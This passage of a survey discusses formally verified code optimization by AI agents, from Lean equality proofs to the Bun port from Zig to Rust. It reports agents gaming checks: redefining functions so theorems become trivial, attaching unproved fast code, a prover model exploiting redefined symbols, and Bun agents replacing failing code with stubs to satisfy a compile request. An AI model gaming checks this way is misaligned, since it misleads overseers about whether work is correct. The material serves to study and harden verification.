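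Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, did find a cautious model. It learned from the output of Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer that postpones some calculations until a program needs the result. Alive2 checked rewrites only after training, when they came from the model in use, which tried again after a rejection. The model made fewer changes than Wyvern, and its code was slower on about 76% of the benchmark programs and as fast or faster on 9.8%.

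The reward can't be the cause here. The model may have learned caution from its examples, because Wyvern had changed only 615 of the 2,307 training functions. The repeated attempts could also have contributed, since simple rewrites are more likely to pass. If so, a checker favors changes it can verify even when it only filters finished rewrites.

The only harm from this bias is slower code. It would be much worse if a model learned to exploit cases the checker doesn't cover. For example, a checker might unroll only eight repetitions of a loop that adds up a list of numbers. A rewrite that stops after the first 100 numbers would agree with the original on every list the checker covers. On longer lists it would be faster but wrong, so a reward for measured speed would favor it. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test cases in which Alive2 gave a wrong answer, probably because of loops. They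 think such errors were rare because neither instcombine nor their reward encourages complex changes to loops. Anyone who extends this training to loops will need a checker that covers any number of repetitions, or at least a bound that the model can't predict.

### Proofs that agents write

*The New Compiler Stack*, a January 2026 survey, described rigorously verifying every such transformation as resource-intensive and still an unsolved problem. Later that year, researchers had agents write the proofs that automatic checkers could not find.

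Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which works on LLVM code and tries to prove that the new version refines the old while also searching for a counterexample. For the proof, a conventional program writes the theorem in Lean, divides it into cases and settles the routine ones, such as those where the old version has already divided by zero. GPT-5.5 proves the remaining cases, and Lean checks the result. Trivet rejects any proof that is incomplete, adds an unapproved assumption or changes the theorem, so the model can't succeed by proving something easier.

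A proof can cover a loop without unrolling it. In one example, the old code divides n by a, rounds down, and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new code divides n by a × b and rounds down. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old code gets 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, while the new code divides 100 by 12 and gets 8. GPT-5.5 found a statement that stays true on every pass: the subtractions already made plus those still possible equal n ÷ (a × b), rounded down. If this holds at the start and each pass preserves it, it also holds at the end, however many passes there were. No subtractions remain at that point, so the old code's count equals the new code's result.

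Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases taken or adapted from real LLVM changes, half of them valid and half invalid. The next table also shows the results when GPT-5.5 had to write the whole proof without the prepared outline. The costs are averages over the cases that both versions solved.

| Cases | Solved with outline | Solved without | Cost with outline | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 valid, no loop | 60 | 47 | $1.47 | $13.23 |
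| 60 invalid, no loop | 60 | 49 | $0.08 | $3.15 |
| 14 valid, with loop | 14 | 12 | $2.93 | $12.70 |
| 14 invalid, with loop | 13 | 13 | $0.24 | $2.29 |

In the one unsolved case, the old code added x to a total n times, and the new code returned x × n. The two versions differ when n is zero and x is poison, though they look equivalent. The old code never uses x and returns 0, while the new code multiplies by x and returns poison. GPT-5.5 did not find this counterexample in its five attempts.

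Among the 30 valid loop-free cases with a fixed number size, Alive2 proved 20 within two hours and Trivet proved all of them, but Liao and colleagues had deliberately made half of these cases hard for Alive2. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. It therefore makes sense to run Alive2 first and use an agent only when it fails. So far, Trivet handles only code that works on whole numbers and doesn't access memory. It can check a loop only if the loop has one simple form and the new version has no loop.

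Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou worked with much larger programs. A *smart contract* is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that often controls money. Ethereum runs it as low-level *bytecode* that nobody can change after deployment. The usual compiler for these contracts has had bugs, so correct source code doesn't guarantee correct bytecode. For each contract, a script drafts a readable specification from the source, and an agent completes it and tests it against the bytecode. Another agent then proves in Lean that the bytecode refines the specification.

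Agents completed such proofs for 35 real contracts with 11,146 lines of source code. GPT-6 Astra worked for 6 to 35 hours on each of the nine most demanding proofs and wrote about 20,000 to 200,000 lines of Lean for each, including script-generated parts. Four of these proofs needed no human input after the first instructions, and the others needed two to six prompts in total. The evaluation ran within a month on two $200 subscriptions, although a flat fee may not reflect the cost of the computing.

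Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. When the source of a wallet contract changed, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours, whereas the original proof took 18. Switching the compiler to a different mode rearranged so much of the bytecode that the repair took 11 hours and 14 prompts.

Some of the human input concerned what the theorem should claim. After 21 hours on a lending contract, the agent reported a case in which the specification succeeds but the bytecode stops with an error. The case requires more *gas*, Ethereum's payment for computation, than any block of transactions can supply, so the researchers restricted the theorem to smaller amounts of gas. Four of the nine theorems have such conditions. Most of these conditions exclude only situations that can't occur, but one assumes that certain stored addresses are valid, which the bytecode doesn't check.

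The proofs also don't compare gas use, the data returned with an error, or *events* (the records that a contract leaves for other software to read), though a user could observe all three. A contract that stopped recording its payments could still pass. The researchers' model of Ethereum can also be wrong. Two proofs stalled because the model returned nothing when a program read 264 or more bytes of memory at once. The agents finished both proofs after the researchers fixed the model.

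The work on specifications also led the agents to a known compiler bug that affected two contracts. The bug can leave old data behind when a contract replaces a stored list, and random tests had missed it in both. The researchers had the agents move to newer compiler versions that fix it.

### Circuits

Chip designers check equivalence routinely. A circuit without memory has a fixed number of input wires and no loops, so a tool can translate it directly into a logical formula over ones and zeros. Alive2's solver translates a program's arithmetic in much the same way, but checking a circuit doesn't require choosing a loop bound. Large circuits can still be hard to check, particularly if they multiply, since multiplication and division are among the operations that Alive2's solver fails on.

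Agents that optimize circuits can therefore use a kind of check engineers already trust. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs, simplified a circuit for the TPU, Google's chip for AI calculations. Ye and colleagues list several 2026 systems that also rewrite or verify circuits. AutoGate and Ares check their rewrites with commercial equivalence tools, while CktFormalizer proves equivalence in Lean for circuits written in a special-purpose language.

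## Faster programs that come with a proof of equality in Lean

A tool such as Alive2 has to prove on its own that two programs are equivalent, which it can't do for many loops or for difficult arithmetic. In work from October 2026, Ye and colleagues had agents write the proof instead. Their agents deliver a faster function with a proof that it returns the same result as the old one on every input, and a small program checks the proof.

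The proofs are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a tool for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to lecture notes from MIT, code, specifications and proofs share one syntax, and users have to trust only one component, the *kernel*. The kernel checks every step of a finished proof against the rules of Lean's logic.

Here are the two versions of the discount code in Lean. The type "Option Nat" covers a missing value and every whole number from zero up.

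```lean
-- reference program
def discount (d : Option Nat) : Nat :=
  match d with
  | none => 10
  | some n => n

-- rewrite
def discount' (d : Option Nat) : Nat :=
  match d with
  | none => 10
  | some n => if n = 0 then 10 else n

theorem same : discount = discount' := sorry
```

In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. The proof that replaces it must cover every possible value of d. If the value is missing, both functions return 10. If it is a number n, the proof must show that n equals "if n = 0 then 10 else n". This is true for every n except zero, a case a tester might forget to try. For zero, the proof would have to show that 0 = 10, which is impossible, so the old code stays in place.

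### Searching for code and proof together

The optimization problem is now

minimize time(f′) subject to a proof that f = f′

In Lean, two functions are equal if they return the same result on every input, so the agent proves that f(x) = f′(x) for an arbitrary x. Errors and changes to stored data count as part of the result if the program expresses them within Lean. The agent may change anything else, including the algorithm and how the program stores its data.

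When a proof attempt fails, the agent can't tell from the failure alone whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is incomplete. It can keep working on the proof, first prove an intermediate statement (a *lemma*), or change the code to make it easier to reason about. Even a very fast rewrite is useless if the agent runs out of time before proving it equal to the original.

Requiring a proof can also lead an agent to write slower code. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, agents had to write both programs and proofs that the programs met a written specification. In five cases, the agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specification. An agent gains nothing from this swap when the goal is speed and the simple version is already the reference program.

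### Keeping the agent away from the reference program

The easiest way for an agent to prove that its new function equals the old one is to edit the old one. To prevent this, the acceptance check of Ye and colleagues, which follows the procedure in Vero, puts the agent's definitions and proof into a fresh copy of the repository, where the reference program is byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent received.

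An agent could also declare "f = f′" as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the theorem would follow at once. The check lists every axiom that a proof depends on and allows only three, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. It also rejects unfinished proofs that contain "sorry", because "sorry" appears in this list.

Another loophole uses a legitimate feature of Lean that lets a programmer attach a second implementation to a function. The compiler runs the second implementation, while proofs refer to the original definition. An agent could submit an exact copy of the reference program, prove in one line that the copy equals the reference, and attach fast code that gives wrong answers. The check forbids such substitutions.

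Agents can find this loophole. While developing Vero, Ye, Lou and colleagues had an agent work on a library for finding shortest paths. The agent defined the function, in effect, as "whatever number is the shortest length", which made every theorem about shortest paths trivial. It then attached an ordinary algorithm for the compiled program to run. The program's output matched the reference implementation's on all 20,440 graphs the researchers generated, so differential testing would have found nothing wrong. The attached algorithm may well have been correct, but the proofs were about a different definition.

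The last rule is that every proof step must go through the kernel. Lean has a command, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a proof step, so the proof also depends on the compiler. In Vero, the check for unapproved axioms rejected 368 results, most often because of this command. Not all of these were attempts to cheat. In one library, GPT-5.5 used native_decide to confirm a true statement about an alphabet of 58 characters. This is ordinary Lean practice, but the kernel doesn't check that step.

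### From a billion branches to a table

One function in the study finds the length of a list's *longest increasing subsequence*, the longest series of numbers picked from the list, in order, in which each is larger than the one before. In the list 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, this subsequence is 1, 2, 3, so the function returns 3.

The reference program considers the numbers one at a time and tries both taking and skipping each. Let helper(L, p) be the most numbers it can still take from the remaining list L, where p is the last number taken, if there is one. If L is empty, the result is 0. If L consists of a number x followed by a list called rest, then

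helper(L, p) = max(1 + helper(rest, x), helper(rest, p))

when nothing has been taken yet or x is larger than p. Otherwise x can't be taken, and the result is helper(rest, p). The code is easy to understand but very slow. On a list of n increasing numbers it explores 2ⁿ branches, which is over a billion for a list of 30.

The agent's rewrite starts from the end of the list and builds a table. For each number, it stores the length of the longest increasing subsequence that begins there, which is one more than the greatest length stored for any later, larger number.

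| Number, from the end | Later numbers that are larger | Stored length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | None | 1 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | None | 1 |

The answer is the largest stored length, 3. A list of 30 numbers needs fewer than 500 lookups in the table. Over the 261 timing inputs, the total time fell from 1.42 seconds to 0.32 milliseconds, a speedup of about 4,468 times.

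It isn't obvious that the two programs agree, because one keeps track of the last number taken and the other stores a length for each position. The agent connected them with a lemma. Let query(T, p) be the largest length stored in table T for a number greater than p, or the largest length of all if p is missing. The lemma states that

query(table(L), p) = helper(L, p) for every list L and every p

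The proof is by *induction*, which means showing that the lemma holds for the empty list and that it still holds whenever the list grows by one number. For the empty list, both sides are 0. Now suppose the lemma holds for the list called rest. Putting x in front of rest adds an entry for x to the table, with length 1 + query(table(rest), x). By the lemma for rest, this equals 1 + helper(rest, x), which is what the reference program gets by taking x. The older entries give query(table(rest), p), which equals helper(rest, p), the result of skipping x. If x is larger than p, both programs return the larger of these two values. Otherwise, both skip x. So the lemma holds for the longer list, and therefore for lists of any length.

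It is important to prove this lemma for every p. The theorem covers only the start of the program, when nothing has been taken and p is missing, but the step for taking x needs the lemma with p equal to x. Induction on the theorem alone would fail at that step.

### Results on 189 functions

This function comes from Verina, a collection of 189 short programming tasks in Lean. Ye and colleagues gave each reference implementation to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent did not see the inputs used for timing. Each proof had to cover all inputs the task permits.

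Agents found faster versions of 156 of the 189 functions (82.5%), each with a proof of equality. Counting functions without an improvement as 1, the geometric mean speedup over all 189 was 1.851 times. This kind of average gives less weight to extreme values than an ordinary one. The median was only 1.117 times. Thirty-eight functions became more than twice as fast. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292 times, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula, much as n(n + 1)/2 replaces the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Verina's reference implementations were written for correctness more than speed, so some had a lot of room for improvement.

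In other cases the agent used a fact about the problem. One function looks for a value that fills more than half of a list. The old version counts every value first. The new one stops as soon as one count passes half the length of the list, which makes it 3.74 times as fast. Stopping early is safe only if no other value could also pass that mark. The agent proved that none could by showing that the counts of two different values can't add up to more than the length of the list.

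The figure of 156 improved functions is probably a little high, because timing is noisy and 85 of them gained 25% or less. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that timed pairs of identical programs and found an average "speedup" of 1.12 times. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem with nine paired runs in alternating order, but they counted any speedup above 1 as an improvement and gave 54 functions a second attempt. This noise can exaggerate the speedups, but it can't cause a wrong function to be accepted.

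### Whole applications, and the tests underneath them

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, a system of agents that ports programs to Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. Three agents each port the whole program with a different strategy. Other agents then write tests, especially for inputs on which the three ports disagree. A conventional program picks the port that agrees best with the original, and repair agents fix its remaining errors. The system keeps a repair only if it fixes a failure without breaking a passing test. It also withholds some tests from the repair agents.

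Agents then chose functions to optimize in 17 of the ports, including a build system and a documentation generator. They produced 92 rewrites with proofs of equality and an average speedup of 1.864 times. One rewrite was of a function in Cheat, a program originally written in Go. The function merges lists of notes and keeps the last note with any given title. The port searched the whole list before adding each note, while the rewrite goes through the notes once, backward, and records the titles it has seen. The proof rules out keeping the wrong note, which is an easy mistake for a programmer to make when reversing the order.

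Ye and colleagues also timed 51 typical uses of the complete applications, three per application. Of these, 47 became faster, but the average speedup was only 1.12 times, because the code outside the rewritten functions took as long as before.

The proofs show only that the optimized program is equal to the Lean port, while a user cares whether it matches the original program. The full argument that it does has three steps, and some are better supported than others.

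| Step | Evidence that behavior stays the same |
|---|---|
| Original program to Lean port | Tests |
| Lean port to optimized Lean program | Proof covering every input |
| Optimized Lean program to machine code | Trust in Lean's compiler and runtime |

The first link is the weakest. Aqueduct ported 40 programs, and Ye and colleagues checked the ports with hidden tests that the originals pass. The ports passed 16,345 of the 18,642 tests, or 87.68%, while ports by a single agent passed 68.17%. The 87.68% covers all 40 ports, and the rate for the 17 that agents optimized may be higher or lower. For 7zip, a file-compression program with about 253,000 lines of code, the port passed 93% of the tests that Aqueduct's own agents had written but only 63% of the hidden ones.

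Even the hidden tests caught only 17 of the 36 small faults that Ye and colleagues planted in nine of the original programs, while Aqueduct's tests caught 28. A port that passes every hidden test could therefore still differ from the original in many ways. The proof guarantees that the optimized version will share any mistakes in the port, such as ignoring a rarely used option.

The optimized programs are still much slower than the originals. On average, the ports took 7.6 times as long as the original programs before optimization and 6.8 times as long afterward, and only 3 of the 51 uses ran faster than in the original. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can prove their optimizations correct than that the method currently saves time in practice.

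Translating the code only for the proof would avoid this slowdown. The tool Aeneas converts a subset of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could optimize a Rust program and prove that the Lean translations of the original and optimized versions are equal, and users would run the optimized Rust. They would then also have to trust the translation. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), which uses Aeneas to verify Rust programs, uses differential testing to check its translations.

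The proofs don't cover reading files, using a network or calling code in other languages, because Lean's logic doesn't define what these operations do. Ye and colleagues had agents select only functions without these operations. They suggest treating a program that uses them as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends, so that agents could prove two such programs equal. Proofs about concurrent programs, which run several tasks at once, would need a definition of which orders of events count as the same. Equality also doesn't cover running time or memory use, so a rewrite that needs ten times as much memory can still be equal to the original.

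### One altered input in 18 quintillion

Suppose that a function takes a 64-bit number, and an agent submits this rewrite:

```lean
def f' (x : UInt64) : UInt64 :=
  if x = 7305882216430915549 then 0 else fast x
```

Here "fast" is a correct, faster version of f, and f does not return 0 for the long number. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quintillion, and the rewrite is wrong on one. The probability that 2,000 random tests include it is

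2,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

or about 1 in 10¹⁶. Even at STOKE's rate of almost 500,000 test runs a second, trying every input would take more than a million years. A fuzzer that reads the code could notice the long number and try it, but an author who wanted to hide the condition could scramble x first and compare the result with a scrambled value.

Requiring a proof of equality catches this. The two functions differ, so the theorem is false and no valid proof exists, whether the difference is an honest mistake, an attempt to earn more reward or a deliberate back door. With a proof, a reviewer could accept code from an untrusted agent without reading the rewrite, as long as the theorem is the right one and the checker works.

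This also changes what the agent may safely see. An agent that knows the test inputs can store their answers, as in the table for the three discounts. Under a proof requirement it can still store answers, but each must be correct, and every other input needs code that works. Ye and colleagues describe a useful form of this. Suppose that g is a very fast function that agrees with f only on inputs with some property P, such as being small. The agent can submit

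h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise

and prove that h equals f everywhere. An agent that knows the timing inputs could still make its speedup look better than it will be in normal use, which is why Ye and colleagues kept them hidden. The proof protects the constraint, but measuring the secondary goal still requires care.

A sound proof checker also makes it less risky to pick the fastest of hundreds of candidates, because it rejects every incorrect one. But if the checker has a flaw, a long search or training run is likely to find it.

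### What people still have to trust

The first concern is the theorem's statement, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless. lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A library that always returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip needs further theorems about the compression format. Proving that a program is equal to a reference program leaves much less room for such gaps.

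A statement can also stay the same word for word while its meaning changes. If an agent redefines "less than" so that every comparison is true, any theorem that uses the symbol becomes much easier to prove. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit this kind of loophole while training to prove mathematical theorems in Lean. The reward required the file to pass Lean's syntax check and the target theorem to stay unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. Around the 80th training step, the success rate shot up. The researchers then wrote a stricter check for cheating in the surrounding code and resumed training from that step.

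| Proofs out of 1,024 that passed | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also has the unchanged theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

Of the 999 proofs that the original reward accepted from the cheating model, 713 (71%) failed the stricter check. After training with that check, the model produced more valid proofs, but 203 (29%) of the 702 that the original reward would have accepted still failed. Ye and colleagues did not train their agents on the acceptance check, but they suggest training future agents on records of optimization attempts, which could create the same pressure to cheat.

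The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. Its strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator, which builds the submission in an isolated environment, rechecks the exported proof outside that environment, and compares the theorem with a trusted copy. Other projects have adopted similar rules. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents may fill in only the proof, and the researchers recheck every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

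The *kernel* can also have bugs. Two serious ones were found in July 2026, and either could make Lean accept any statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it did not affect users of comparator. A few days later, Ramana Kumar used the second in a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this bug worked even against comparator.

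In an account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean developers add that Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. It passed because of a second, unrelated bug, which had already been fixed in nanoda's current version. The developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the report. They conclude that checking with two independent kernels still helps, because an attacker then needs a flaw in both, but that users must keep both up to date.

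Ye and colleagues timed the Verina functions with Lean 4.18.0, which predates these fixes. If they used the same version to check the proofs, the kernel may have had both bugs. This is very unlikely to have affected their results, because exploiting the Collatz bug requires unusual code that passes a definition directly to the kernel, and most of the rewrites they describe rely on ordinary arguments about lists and loops. Anyone who doubts the results can replay the proofs in a current version of Lean.

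The *compiler* turns proved definitions into machine code, and the proof doesn't cover that step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a string. If a program tried to extract one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits used native_decide to turn this contradiction into a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel-only rule would reject that proof, but it can't help an honest agent whose rewrite uses the faulty function. The agent could prove the rewrite equal to the reference program, and the compiled version could still return something else.

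Compiled programs also depend on Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and reads files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports a spring 2026 test of lean-zip. A Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing trials without being told that the code was verified. The trials found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in the runtime, which is written in C++. When a program asked to read a number of bytes close to the 64-bit maximum, the runtime added 24 to the number, the sum wrapped around to a small value, and the program then wrote past the end of a tiny block of memory. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error. The same file exposed another fault in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, about which the agents that built lean-zip had proved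 nothing. That part tried to reserve as much memory as the file's claimed size, without checking the claim, and the program crashed.

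## Bun: half a million lines moved from Zig to Rust under a test suite

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside the browser, as Node.js does. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Unlike the Lean rewrites, the new version had no proof of equality with the original, and the main acceptance check was Bun's own test suite.

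*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the port. Jarred Sumner created Bun and led the port, so he knows the details firsthand, but he also has an interest in the port looking good. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes both Claude, the model that did the translating, and Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Bun.

The secondary goal was fewer crashes and memory leaks. Zig leaves freeing memory to the programmer, and Bun's developers kept making mistakes such as using memory after freeing it or freeing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes, and Rust runs cleanup code automatically once a value is no longer in use. In blocks marked "unsafe", the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks.

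| The port | |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Lines added by the port | 1,009,272 |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days |
| Claude agents working at once | about 64 |
| Cost at list prices | about $165,000 |

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have spent that year.

### Keeping the port mechanical

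The plan was to produce Rust code that looked like a direct, file-by-file translation of the Zig, with the same architecture. Style improvements could wait until after the release. Such a translation is easy to compare with the original, and developers who know the old code can still navigate it.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document recorded how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to stay valid, information that Rust requires and Zig code doesn't include.

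The guide, reproduced in *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026), asked each agent to capture the logic of one file faithfully, even if the result didn't compile yet. Gergely quotes some of its rules in *The Pulse*. Agents could not use Rust's own asynchronous functions, because the Zig code used callbacks, and they had to leave a note if Rust's memory rules forced them to rearrange code. According to Doolpa's *Bun Begins AI-Assisted Port from Zig to Rust* (2026), they also had to add a "TODO" comment to anything they couldn't translate confidently.

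After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Once the agents had written the Rust code, they fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. In the automated test runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor on May 14, the day of the merge.

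The tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, so the same tests can run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing a result with the expected one. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port, and checked by hand that they were running. The check mattered because the easiest way for an agent to get rid of a failing test is to disable it.

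### Two reviewers for every author

Two other Claude agents reviewed each agent's code, and a fourth agent then applied their suggestions. Sumner calls this *adversarial review*. Each reviewer started with a fresh context and saw the change but not the author's reasoning. Reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. For newly translated files, they also checked that the Rust matched the Zig and followed the written rules. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks authors, human or AI, are inclined to accept their own code.

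One of the bugs they caught involved closing a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. The new code compiled and looked plausible. It handed the pipe to a C library that closes it a moment later, but Rust's automatic cleanup, a main reason for choosing the language, freed the pipe's memory as soon as the surrounding block ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again, which is the kind of error the port was supposed to prevent.

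The reviewers also helped stop a shortcut. When Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with *stubs*, placeholders that compile but don't do the work. This met the literal request, much as some of the GPU kernels met the timing test without doing the calculation. Agents also began to write long comments justifying their workarounds.

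Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule: if a workaround needs a paragraph to justify it, the code is wrong and the author must fix it. A few hours later, the stubs and long comments had stopped appearing. The rule is clever because a reviewer may struggle to tell whether a justification is sound but can easily see that it is long. An agent could get around the rule by writing the workaround without the comment, though Sumner doesn't report this happening. Many remaining stubs would also have failed the tests later, except in features without tests.

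### Nineteen known regressions

By July 8, the team knew of 19 *regressions* (things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one) and had fixed them all. That is about one per 28,000 lines of Zig. The rate seems very low next to the error rates Dristi and Dwyer found for single Python functions, but they searched for differences with a fuzzer, while the 19 are only the regressions somebody noticed.

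According to Sumner, most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. The clearest case is an *assertion* inside Bun itself, a statement that checks the programmer's assumptions while the program runs. Slightly simplified, the two versions were:

```
// Zig
assert(insert_stale(file) == expected_index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_index);
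```

The call to "insert_stale" returns a number for the check and also adds a file to the list that Bun uses for *hot reloading*, which updates a web page while a developer edits its code. Zig's "assert" is an ordinary function, so Zig always runs the call inside it. But Rust's "debug_assert!" is a macro, and Rust removes the whole line from release builds, the optimized versions that users receive.

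| Build | Zig version adds the file | Rust version adds the file |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes | No |

Hot reloading therefore broke in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages, but only in the release build. A developer would not have been able to reproduce the problem in a debug build. A safe translation would call the function first and then assert something about its result.

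Another regression came from an unfinished piece of work. Bun keeps the long file names it encounters in one shared table, which continues in overflow blocks once its first part is full. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. The agent that translated this code used 64 as a stand-in, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, and nobody replaced it. Sumner's figures fit a first part of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 usable blocks:

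Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects have more than 270,272 long file names. When those projects filled the table, they also hit an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where an index went one place too far. On macOS and Linux, the team had built the Zig version without *bounds checks*, which stop a program when it reaches past the end of a list. The Zig version would therefore have written into memory it shouldn't touch, but only after 8.4 million names. The Rust version keeps these checks, so it crashed instead, after about a thirtieth as many names.

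Other regressions were smaller. The Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text files, but the Rust function that replaced it stopped the program. Bun's code for coloring its output also ran after package names had been inserted instead of before, so it treated part of a link as a color marker and displayed the package "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

### Why the tests and the reviewers missed them

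A reviewer who compares two files looks for places where they differ, but the two assertion lines are nearly identical. The difference is in how each language defines an assertion. A mechanical port produces many nearly identical lines. Porting mechanically was probably still the right choice, because most lines that look the same also do the same thing, and a freer translation would have given the agents more chances to make mistakes.

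The two reviewers were also less independent than two people would be, because both were copies of the model that wrote the code. Suppose that each reviewer catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognize, but that the model never recognizes 10% of all errors. The share that gets past two reviewers is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20² = 13.6%

and with ten reviewers it is still 10%. A different model, or a tool that runs the code, might catch some of what is left. Sumner gives examples of what the reviewers found but no overall count, so it is impossible to estimate the real percentages.

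The tests have a different weakness. Developers tend to write tests for mistakes they have made or can imagine making, which in Bun's case were mistakes in Zig, but a port introduces new kinds of mistakes. Nobody working on the Zig version had a reason to test whether an assertion's side effect survives in a release build, because in Zig it always does. Catching the mistake in the table of file names would have required a test with more than 270,000 file names.

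Some of these errors are easy to find once somebody knows to look for them. A simple search can list every "debug_assert!" that contains a function call, or every comment that mentions a stand-in. Since the agents had to mark anything they were unsure of, searching for those marks before the merge could have found the 64.

### A test that failed because the program had improved

One of Bun's tests gives it a TOML settings file with tables nested 25,000 deep. The Zig version ran out of stack memory, which fills up as function calls nest, and reported an error. The test required this error because an error is better than a crash. The Rust version needs less stack memory, so it read the whole file correctly and failed the test.

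This changed Bun's observable behavior, but hardly in a way that users would complain about. The test's author wanted to make sure that Bun doesn't crash, and wrote the error into the test because that was what happened instead of a crash. Sumner doesn't explain how the team got the test to pass. Since no test was skipped or deleted, somebody must have changed either the test, perhaps by nesting the tables more deeply, or the parser. A promise not to delete tests therefore also needs to cover edits to them.

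Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, from memory leaks to help text in the wrong color. One of them leaked about 3 MB each time a running program called the bundler.

| Builds in one process | Memory, Zig version | Memory, Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

The port was meant to get rid of leaks and crashes, which nobody depends on, but all 128 fixes violate strict equivalence. The team wanted something closer to the conditional equivalence that Charalambous and colleagues describe, in which the new version must agree with the old one wherever the old one behaved acceptably. Nobody wrote down what counted as acceptable. The tests settled some cases, and Sumner's team decided the others as they came up.

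The first merge was close to a pure port, but the stable release combined it with three months of other changes, which makes the port harder to judge.

### After the stable release

Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, announced the stable release on August 20. By then Bun passed 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than version 1.3 had. About two weeks later, Bun published version 1.4.1 with 202 fixes, at least 15 of them for problems that the team labeled as regressions in 1.4.0. They include the following:

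- Network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early.
- A command to delete a folder and everything in it failed with an error, which affected a database package from the company Prisma.
- On macOS, Bun couldn't find some addresses on private company networks.
- A network download could lose its last part if the server closed the connection while Bun was still uploading.

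The team doesn't say which of these came from the port, and some probably didn't. One affected how JavaScript turns a list that contains itself into text. The JavaScript engine normally does that, and Bun's engine is written in C++ and wasn't translated. Others could have come from new features, since the team had also rewritten Bun's code for web connections.

Ordinary development causes regressions too. Bun released version 1.4.2 a day after 1.4.1, partly to fix two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. One made the bundler give two variables the same name, so programs using a popular web framework failed to load. In rarer cases, the program ran but calculated the wrong values. To tell whether the port made Bun less reliable, someone would have to compare these numbers with the regressions in earlier releases of a similar size.

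### Kelley's objections

The best-known critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. Kelley had doubted that AI could manage such a port, but accepts in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that it did. Kelley isn't a neutral judge either. The Zig project's relationship with Bun had broken down, and Kelley writes about Sumner with open bitterness.

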